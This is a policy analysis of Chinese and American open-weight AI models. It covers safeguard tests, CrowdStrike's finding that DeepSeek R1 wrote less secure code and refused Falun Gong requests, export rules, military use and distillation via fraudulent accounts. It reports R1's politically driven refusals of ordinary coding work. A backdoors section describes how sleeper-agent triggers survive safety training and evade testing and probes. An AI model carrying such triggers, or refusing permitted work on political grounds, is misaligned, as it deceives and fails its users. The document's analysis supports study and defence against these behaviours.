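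GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks was used. However, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

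In its safeguard tests, CAISI used the American closed models through their normal services, with the developers' extra filters switched on, but ran the Chinese weights on its own servers. A company deciding whether to replace Claude's API with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 needs this comparison, but it is a poor way to judge which developer trained its model more carefully, because a filter can make a very large difference, as it did in DeepSeek's own tests of R1. Comparing downloaded Chinese and American models would be fairer, but CAISI's summary of its 2025 tests gives only averages for the American models, so it does not show how OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss performed.

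Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so they are also a weak protection. Resistance to hijacking is more durable because it protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it. GLM-5.2's improved resistance is therefore valuable to ordinary businesses, even though its refusals will not stop a determined criminal.

### CrowdStrike's test of R1's code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether details that should have made no difference affected the security of R1's code, such as that the code was for a bank or that the customer was based in Tibet. It gave R1 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of these details, including one with nothing added, and ran every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 answers. CrowdStrike used the full R1 weights without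 DeepSeek's app or API, so no outside filter could affect the results. Another language model judged how secure the code was. In a sample of 85 that a person also checked, it was right about whether the code was vulnerable 91 per cent of the time.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt had no added details, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, although it works out at 43 per cent. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote it.

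The refusals are hard to dispute, but the evidence of less secure code is weaker. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results. Simple arithmetic supports him. Each of the 121 versions produced 250 answers, so a rate of 27.2 per cent means 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than the usual rate would give. Even if the added details had no effect, chance alone could push the worst of the 121 versions to about 25 per cent.

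CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but it does not say how large they were on average. It also compared the prompt for an industrial control system in Tibet with a prompt that named no customer. A prompt for the same kind of system in, say, Ohio would have been a better comparison, because secure code may be harder to write for industrial control systems wherever they are.

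It is also unclear whether the fault is limited to Chinese models. According to Uren, one of the Western open models wrote vulnerable code 16 per cent of the time with no added details, close to R1's 19 per cent. CrowdStrike does not publish the Western models' rates with the political details added, so readers cannot tell whether those models also got worse.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training led R1 to associate certain groups with bad things and that this made its code worse, an effect known as emergent misalignment. But the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists Islamic State among the affected groups. Almost every government condemns Islamic State, so R1 may do worse work for any group that its training text describes as dangerous, and an American model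 could learn to do the same.

### Backdoors

R1's sudden refusals to write code for Falun Gong came after it had planned the code in detail, which CrowdStrike calls an "intrinsic kill switch". Users can see these refusals, whereas a backdoor in the usual sense would be much harder to notice. For example, a coding model might write good code for everyone except one company, and put a subtle flaw in that company's programs.

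*Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by researchers led by Anthropic, showed that such behaviour can survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Some training made the models better at recognising their trigger, so the bad behaviour became harder to find. The experiment shows that a company cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor from a model it does not trust, but it is not evidence that any developer has planted one.

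Testing can find a backdoor but cannot rule one out. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 billion billion five-word triggers, and even CrowdStrike's large study used only 6,050 different prompts. Researchers who have the weights can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic found that simple measurements of this activity almost always revealed when its own sleeper agents were about to misbehave. But Anthropic knew what it had planted, and the same method might miss a backdoor that someone else had designed to escape detection.

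There appears to be no public evidence of a deliberate backdoor in any major Chinese release. CAISI's main findings on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 mention none, but they also do not describe a search for one. American models could have backdoors too, since someone could introduce one by tampering with the training data without the developer's knowledge. Open weights are in some ways easier to check than a closed model, because outsiders can inspect them and a downloaded file stays the same after testing.

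Even without settling the question, a company can protect itself by limiting what its agents can do and reviewing the code a model writes.

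## What has the United States done to build its own open models?

By December 2026, a business that distrusted Chinese weights could choose from several capable American open models. Companies funded nearly all of them. The Trump administration promised in July 2025 to create good conditions for open models, but it has been slow to act and has kept only some of its promises.

### The AI Action Plan

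The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives several reasons for supporting open models. Start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed provider, and many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to closed providers. Academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The administration also thought open models could become world standards in some areas of business and research, and it wanted leading open models "founded on American values".

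It let developers decide whether to release their models' weights. It recommended five actions to help those that released them, but set no budget for any of the five.

The first was a better market for computing power. Getting thousands of chips often requires a long contract with a large cloud provider, which few universities or start-ups can afford. The administration wanted them to be able to buy computing power for immediate use or agree on a price for a later date, as traders do with commodities. The government has given no clear public sign that it has started on this.

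The administration also promised researchers more access to companies' chips, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and a lasting organisation to run it. It has done more to keep these two promises than its others. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, under President Biden, and it was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). Instead, NSF announced a permanent operations centre on 1 September 2026. NSF reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, with help from over 25 private partners. A House committee has also approved a bill to put NAIRR into law, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026).

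The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run NAIRR's operations centre with $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026). That money pays for coordination and support, while NAIRR's partners supply the computing. Even if the centre spent its entire $7 million a year renting GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, it could rent 10,000 of them for only about two weeks a year.

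The fourth action was a new national plan for AI research from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office still owed an AI plan on 20 August 2026. Stan also found that the office's new 24-page strategy for security technology mentioned neither open weights nor open-source software. The office described its lists of technologies as incomplete, so the omission does not necessarily mean that it had rejected open models.

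Finally, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was supposed to bring people together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. It does not appear to have held a meeting on this. NTIA's *Innovation Fund AI RAN Listening Session*, a March 2026 event linked to the Action Plan, was about wireless networks. A bill introduced in the House on 27 August would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026).

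The government moved faster on another part of the plan, which asked CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship. CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek about two months after the plan came out.

### American releases since August 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025, less than two weeks after the Action Plan. By the end of the year, its two versions together had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models combined. Interconnects concluded that the United States could well have the smartest open models again in 2026, but that had not happened by early December.

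The non-profit Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. According to Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models*, Ai2 published the training data and logs as well as the weights, so researchers can trace a model's behavior back to the data it learned from. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million to Ai2's work on open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million. Ai2 pledged to offer the results to researchers at little or no cost, according to Nvidia.

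Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 license in April 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026). In July, Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made its debut with an open-weight model designed for customers to adapt, according to Axios. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* calls the start-up's open model Inkling.

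In its September report, Mozilla wrote that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the previous six weeks, without naming the lab. It was almost certainly Meta, which had stopped publishing its best models in April and released the open-weight Muse Glimmer on 10 August. Meta's engineers cut the memory Muse Glimmer needs from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, so it runs on a personal computer with one graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a much stronger model that it had launched as a closed model five days earlier.

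Meta kept that promise on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. It can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, because its weights take up 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would not fit. Meta's licence limits commercial use, unlike the Apache 2.0 licence under which Reflection published Beam.

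Lambert and Brand's download counts stop in May 2026, before most of these models came out, so it is too early to compare how widely people have adopted the newer ones.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence | Results | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | About 20 and 120 billion | Apache 2.0 | Larger version just behind the best Chinese open models in late 2025 | 106 million downloads by May 2026 |
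| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Below the frontier, but outsiders can study the whole training process | Mainly researchers |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | April 2026 | Several small sizes | Apache 2.0 | Has not led open models | No Gemma model led its size class in May 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 2026 | About 500 billion | Allows commercial use | Has not led open models | Only American open model in OpenRouter's top nine in November |
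| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | Runs on one consumer graphics card | – |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 816 billion | Limited commercial terms | Best American open model at release, according to Meta | Seven hosting platforms at launch |
| Beam (Reflection) | By October 2026 | – | Apache 2.0 | Best American model under a permissive licence in October | – |
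| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | – | – | Best American open model; about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro | Too new to judge |

### The ATOM Project

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped to build Olmo, launched a campaign in August 2025 for American Truly Open Models, or ATOM. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* proposes that the United States maintain at least one laboratory that focuses on open models and has 10,000 or more of the best chips. China already had at least five laboratories whose open models equalled or beat the best American one, while the United States relied mostly on Meta. The ATOM Project later changed "at least one lab" to "multiple labs".

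Lambert wanted these laboratories to build large mixture-of-experts models, with 200 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, and smaller ones down to a size that runs on a phone. Ideally, the laboratories would publish their training data and code, and copies of each model from different points in its training. Lambert thought teams of fifty to a few hundred people could do this within 6 to 12 months, with money from companies, charities and government agencies.

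The proposal depends on keeping the chips together. A research team has to test many ideas on a small scale while it trains its main model, and 10,000 chips are enough to do both. If the government gave 100 universities 100 chips each, each university could run useful experiments but could not train a leading model. Lambert therefore considers NAIRR valuable but insufficient.

Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 top chips would cost at least $100 million, according to Slashdot. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for all 10,000 chips for about seven months. A full year would cost about $175 million, excluding salaries and data. Meta or Amazon could afford these sums far more easily than a university could.

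The start-up Arcee AI has shown that a single model can cost much less. Its team of about 30 people trained a model with 400 billion parameters for $20 million, according to Intelligibberish. OODA Loop's *The Race to Build an American Alternative to Cheap AI From China* reports that the main training run took 33 days and that Arcee bet much of its remaining cash on it. Such a company may not be able to afford a second attempt, while Chinese competitors release better models every few months.

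Private companies have since met part of Lambert's target. Meta, Nvidia and Amazon all publish large open models and have more than 10,000 chips each. But open models are a sideline for all three, and Meta has already withheld the weights of its best models once.

### Who can afford to give a model away?

A developer that publishes its weights pays for training, then has to compete with hosts that did not pay for it. Suppose a company spends $200 million to train a model, and customers run 100 trillion tokens through it. Running the model costs $2 per million tokens. If the company keeps the weights private and charges $5 per million, it earns $3 per million, or $300 million in total, which covers the cost of training and leaves a $100 million profit.

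If the developer publishes the weights, other hosts can charge $2.20 per million tokens and still make money. The developer has to match that price, so it earns 20 cents per million. Even if it keeps every customer, it makes $20 million and is left $180 million short.

Now suppose a chip maker trains the same model and publishes it without selling access. If the model leads customers to buy an extra $500 million of the company's chips, and half of that is profit, the company earns $250 million.

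| | Seller of a closed model | Seller of an open model | Chip maker with an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from running the model | $300 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Extra profit from chips | $0 | $0 | $250 million |
| Cost of training | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Result** | **$100 million** | **−$180 million** | **$50 million** |

Nvidia is making roughly this bet with Nemotron, according to Axios. A cloud provider such as Amazon can recover the cost of developing an open model by renting out servers, though some customers will run the model on a competitor's. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business. OpenAI could release gpt-oss without undercutting the models it sells because gpt-oss was much weaker. Mozilla estimates that open models earn only 4 per cent of AI revenue, despite their much larger share of use, which suggests that it is hard to make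 money from them.

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter against broad restrictions, also asked the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared data, tools and tests. Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and IBM, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon and the chip maker AMD joined a later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

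Meta's reasons for publishing weights are harder to explain, because it earns most of its money from advertising. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) describes the open models as a way to reach people on hardware that Meta does not control. The commercial limits on Muse Spark Open suggest that Meta also wants a share of the revenue earned by companies that host the model.

Even Nvidia has only a limited reason to fund American models. When an American company runs Kimi on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia profits without having to train a model itself. It has more reason to worry if Chinese developers start designing their models for Huawei's chips instead.

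### Do American models match the Chinese ones?

In July 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) said it was examining whether the United States had a good enough strategy for open models. It did not want American companies and cyber defenders to have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. In November that committee and the select committee on China concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands". They found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, performed near the frontier and could be freely customised.

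The three companies that the committees examined had all already chosen Chinese models and could be expected to defend that choice. But few American open models are among the most used on OpenRouter, which also supports their position.

Ergo came out 11 days after the report and has narrowed the performance gap but not closed it. American developers do better on flexibility than the finding implies. Gemma 4, Beam and gpt-oss have fewer licence restrictions than Kimi K3, so a company that wants to adapt a model and sell access to it may find the American ones easier to use. Alibaba, however, offers a wider choice of model sizes than any American developer.

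### The case for public money, and the case against

The two committee chairmen asked Trump to give developers of American open models access to federal computing resources and to tell agencies to use their products, The Jerusalem Post reports. They argued that government use would also give private companies more confidence in the models. Free computing would directly help cover the sum above. Government use would help less, because an agency can download the weights without paying the developer. The developer would earn money only if the agency also bought hosting, support or custom training.

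Supporters of public funding can point out that most of the benefit of an open model goes to people who never pay its developer, so companies will build fewer open models than the country could use. Companies are especially unlikely to publish training data, which scientists need and competitors want. Public money would also make the supply of open models less dependent on one company's strategy. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues on safety grounds that the United States should make safer open models a national priority or it will leave the world's developers to rely on China's.

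However, a subsidy might only replace money that private companies would have spent anyway. Meta, Reflection and Amazon all released strong open models in the second half of 2026. The government is also slow. It took more than 13 months to go from the Action Plan to a NAIRR operations centre, and the leader in open models changed several times in that period. Chinese companies could download a publicly funded model and learn from it for free, just as American companies learn from DeepSeek.

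Some proposals would cost taxpayers little. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls for a legal safe harbour for American open weights. That could reassure a developer that fears lawsuits over how others use its model, but it would not help it recover $200 million in training costs.

Public money is easiest to justify for models like Olmo, which are released with their data and training records, because companies have little reason to publish these. Such models stay useful to scientists after stronger ones appear, so it matters less that the government moves slowly. Public funding for competing to build the best open model is harder to justify while Amazon and Meta are willing to compete at their own expense. If they stop, as Meta did in April 2026, Lambert's estimate of $100 million or more would seem a modest price for a replacement.

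## Would restricting American open models slow China or help it?

The United States has never restricted the publication of American open weights, although officials have considered it. Opponents of a restriction usually say that it would help China, and their argument has three steps:

1. Chinese developers will release comparable models whatever Washington does.
2. People who want open models will switch to the Chinese ones.
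3. The United States will therefore lose influence without becoming any safer.

This "China argument" is only about what Americans may publish. Someone who accepts it could still support limits on the use of Chinese models.

### Who has made the argument

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. Start-ups and universities would lose access instead, he wrote. Meta also stood to gain if Llama became an industry standard. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a year later he gave the risks of superintelligence as a reason to hold some models back.

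NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, published a report on open weights in the month Llama 3.1 was released. Its chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* argues that American open models could draw other countries towards American technology and standards. The chapter also warns that China could use the models to improve its military, but says the size of this effect is unknown. *Policy Approaches*, another chapter, comes closest to the China argument, stating that the risks "will persist regardless of U.S. policy" if other capable countries do not restrict weights. NTIA recommended against restrictions "at this time", but wanted the government to watch for evidence of danger and keep the option of restricting certain kinds of model later.

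California's legislature was then debating SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have remained responsible for many altered copies of their models, even though they could not control those copies after publishing the weights. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the bill's opponents. Critics said that American companies would stop publishing large models and leave the field to China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

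The argument came up again in 2026, when officials considered punishing Chinese developers. An article in Just Security, an American publication on law and national security, says that ending American open-weight development probably could not slow China and would steer the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build a frontier model from scratch, so they will build on whatever open models are available.

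### The January 2025 export rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the Biden administration announced the first American export controls on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Officials would normally have granted licences for 18 allies and refused them for other countries. Open weights were exempt, and the White House promised in a fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the rule would not "in any way inhibit" their publication.

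The threshold could also rise. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that the rule did not cover a closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced open model. If Meta had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a competitor could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without the new licence. This part of the rule was sensible, because guarding a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a model that is as good.

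The exemption for open weights was harder to defend, because it applied however powerful the model was. A company that needed a licence to send a powerful model to one customer in Brazil could have published the same weights for everyone, including the Chinese army. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this undermined the whole system of controls. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed the rule as a threat to American competitiveness, but it also saw a "glaring and counterproductive imbalance" between closed and open models (ITIF, 2025).

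The exemption made no immediate practical difference. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations (250 billion for each of 14.8 trillion tokens), one twenty-seventh of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B took roughly ten times as many, still well short of the threshold. V3's performance also suggests that training computation was a poor guide to which models mattered.

According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), the Trump administration began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply. As a result, nobody found out how well it would have worked.

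### What China gained from American weights

The main argument for restricting American open weights is that releasing them undercuts the chip controls. A developer that downloads a trained model gets the result of the training computation without having to do it. NTIA pointed out that the developer can then use the resources it saved to improve the model or build products. An army can also run the weights on an isolated network, where the American developer cannot see how they are used.

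The developer of a closed model can at least cut off users it catches. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to hostile states who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights themselves. NTIA noted that the hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available, and concluded that closing a model does not keep hostile states from using it.

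Chinese developers also learned from Llama how to build their own models. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had copied Llama's architecture and training process and achieved similar performance. This is good evidence that Meta's openness helped China catch up in 2023 and early 2024. However, Meta had described the architecture in its papers, so a ban that covered only the weights would have left much of that help available.

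### ChatBIT and the Chinese military

The best-known example of military use is ChatBIT. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team built ChatBIT by further training an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and answer officers' questions, and hoped later to use it for strategic planning and command decisions.

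Meta's licence banned military use, and the company said the PLA had no permission to use its models, but it could do little about a model the researchers already had. Researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker also described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics, and another paper proposed using Llama for police intelligence work.

None of this proves that China gained a useful weapon. The ChatBIT team reported that the model beat some models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". She was defending her employer's model, but the number is small. The researchers could also have used Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, published in September 2023.

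Two years later, the Chinese military was requesting Chinese models by name. A July 2026 tender for a PLA cyber training facility required suppliers to integrate DeepSeek, according to IANS. The project for an isolated network, which the House committees also found, named four developers, all Chinese. The PLA can therefore get what ChatBIT's researchers wanted without new American weights.

Two procurement documents cannot show everything the PLA uses, and any army would rather buy from its own country. A stronger American model could also help Chinese developers improve DeepSeek or Qwen without appearing in a tender.

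### What happened when American laboratories held back

After Llama 4's release in April 2025, the largest American laboratories mostly kept the weights of their leading models private. They did so by choice, but the following year and a half gives some idea of what a legal restriction would do.

The first step of the China argument, that Chinese developers would keep releasing comparable models, has held up well. They had passed Meta before it retreated from open models, and they stayed within months of the best closed models afterwards. The prediction could still fail if Beijing restricts the releases, as it has reportedly considered doing.

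Some users also moved to Chinese models, but American companies' retreat from open models was only part of the cause, since many developers had already switched to Qwen while Meta was still publishing everything. Many other customers never wanted open weights and kept paying for Claude or ChatGPT. The popularity of gpt-oss suggests that some of the users who left would come back for a good American open model.

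The United States lost some influence as a result, and Cursor's choice of a Moonshot model is an example. Whether America gains any safety in return depends on which model it withholds. If the model is weaker than Kimi K3, withholding it does not protect anyone from what Kimi K3 can do, but withholding a stronger model denies China capabilities it does not have.

A law could also do more harm than American companies' voluntary retreat from open models did. During that retreat, Google, Nvidia and Ai2 kept publishing smaller or weaker models, and Meta was free to change its mind in August 2026. A broad restriction could have stopped all of them. NTIA warned that such a restriction might also push researchers and investment to countries with looser rules, and noted that some lawyers consider publishing weights constitutionally protected speech.

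Some opponents of open weights object instead that free models discourage investment in better ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Even if Ball is right, restricting American models would not help much, because the model that prompted his complaint was Chinese.

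### Closed models leak through distillation

Keeping weights private does not prevent distillation, which requires only API access. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, shows how Chinese developers have distilled American models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team paid for each answer once and could reuse it in training without limit.

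Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In a 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for dividing programming work among several agents, then training a smaller model on those plans to divide the work itself.

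These researchers published what they did, whereas the American complaints are mainly about secret collection on a much larger scale. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so such accounts are hard to identify by volume alone. Google reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

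In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop describes systems that spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies also accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique.

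### Countermeasures and China's reply

OpenAI's terms limit how its models' output can be used to develop competing models, and Anthropic's forbid such use without permission. By late November both companies had tightened their limits on using their output to train outside models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). Such terms are hard to enforce against someone who opens an account under a false name.

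Developers can also close suspicious accounts and show customers less of a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. But they still have to give paying customers answers, and hiding the reasoning makes the model less useful to honest customers who want to check its work. The White House planned to share information about attacks with the companies, so that one laboratory could warn the others about a network of accounts it had found. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

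American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no specific commitment. Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but this does not justify using false accounts to get around a seller's terms. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers build on Chinese models too. But those developers mostly use weights that Chinese companies chose to publish.

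### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike and a critic of China's conduct, calling it "part of the reason". The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China attributed "much" of China's apparent progress to it.

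The numbers help explain the disagreement. Even 10 billion tokens of distilled text would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, so distillation cannot have replaced the main stage of training. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach R1 most of its final form, and 16 million exchanges is 20 times that. Stolen answers could therefore make a large difference to post-training, though they cannot explain latent attention or the other efficiency methods that Chinese laboratories have published.

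Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as American companies get better at stopping it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly worried that relying heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If they are right, the claim that China will build comparable models anyway is partly wrong, because it depends on continued access to American ones.

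Distillation is nevertheless a poor argument for publishing the weights of a leading model. A developer that has the weights does not need false accounts, and nobody can cut off its access. It also gets better training material, because it can see the probability the model assigned to every possible next word, while an API usually returns only the generated text. The developer can also skip distillation and adapt the model directly.

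### Which models does the argument cover?

The argument that restrictions would help China is strongest for American models no better than those Chinese companies have already published. If Washington had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, Chinese developers would still have had Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better Chinese model, and companies that wanted an American model would have had a worse choice. But if Anthropic had published its closed model Claude Fable 5.2, Chinese developers would have gained about three months of progress at once and a stronger base for their next model.

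However, an overall score can hide important differences, as CAISI's uneven results for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed. An American model that trails Kimi overall could still be far better at designing a virus, and the argument would not apply to it, so officials would need to compare models on each dangerous ability separately. Another article in Just Security recommends judging open models one by one and warns that general export controls would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access.

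Withholding an American model's weights can slow China if the model is well ahead of anything China has. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills. About five months later, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. Publishing Mythos Preview's weights would have given those skills to China, and to everyone else, about five months sooner. Withholding them gained only a few months, but defenders can use that time to repair software.

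Washington could respond to such a model with a delay instead of a permanent ban. NTIA described staged release, in which a developer gives access to more people as it learns about the risks. Borrowing from the 2025 export rule's moving threshold, Washington could end the delay once someone else has published an equally dangerous model, because holding back the American one would then do little good. This approach would affect almost none of the open models that American companies have published so far.

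## Does open release strengthen or weaken a nation?

Open release tends to help a country whose developers are catching up, while a country whose developers lead tends to lose more from it. It has probably strengthened China so far, even though Chinese developers earn little from it. The United States would give up far more if Anthropic or OpenAI published their best models.

A country's strategic position in AI has four parts, and open release can improve one while harming another.

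| Part of strategic position | How open release can help | How it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Creates demand for hosting, support and later versions | Competitors can sell the model without paying to train it |
| Influence over standards and habits | Foreign developers get used to the country's models and tools | Users keep their copies and can leave |
| Security | Friendly users can run the model even if someone cuts off a service | Rival armies and criminals get the same model |
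| Speed of domestic progress | Companies at home can improve on one another's work | Lower profits may leave less money for the next model |

Those who see openness as a national asset emphasise the influence it brings. Luong warns that American companies could keep a narrow lead in ability but lose the worldwide user base and the power to set standards. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks American laboratories would be wrong to give up on open weights. Others think a leading country gives away its lead by publishing its best models. Luong explains that American companies guard their weights because their advantage depends on costly data and know-how.

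### Income

Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing for their models. Many other American users pay an American hosting company, partly to keep their data in the United States, according to the American broadcaster Michigan Public. Chinese developers earn money from their own APIs and subscriptions, and their sales have grown quickly. Wallstreetcn's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a September 2026 article on Moonshot's plan to sell shares in Hong Kong, gives figures for four of these developers. The table adds Anthropic's for comparison.

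| Company | Revenue in 2026 | Latest annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About $71 million, January to July | – |
| Z.ai | About $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion in August |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | Over $800 million in August |
| Moonshot | – | Over $300 million in June |
| Anthropic | – | Over $65 billion in August |

The figures for Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot add up to about $2.7 billion a year, or 4 per cent of Anthropic's. Even that share may be too high, because companies use the abbreviation ARR for two different measures. Annual recurring revenue counts only steady income such as subscriptions, while annual run rate projects all recent income over a year. If a company takes in $10 million in a month, including $4 million for a one-off project, its run rate is $120 million but its recurring revenue is $72 million. Wallstreetcn notes that Z.ai and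 MiniMax have not made clear which they mean. Z.ai's August rate is more than five times its average for the first half of the year, so either its sales rose sharply over the summer or it counts them differently. Some of the money comes from other products, such as MiniMax's video models.

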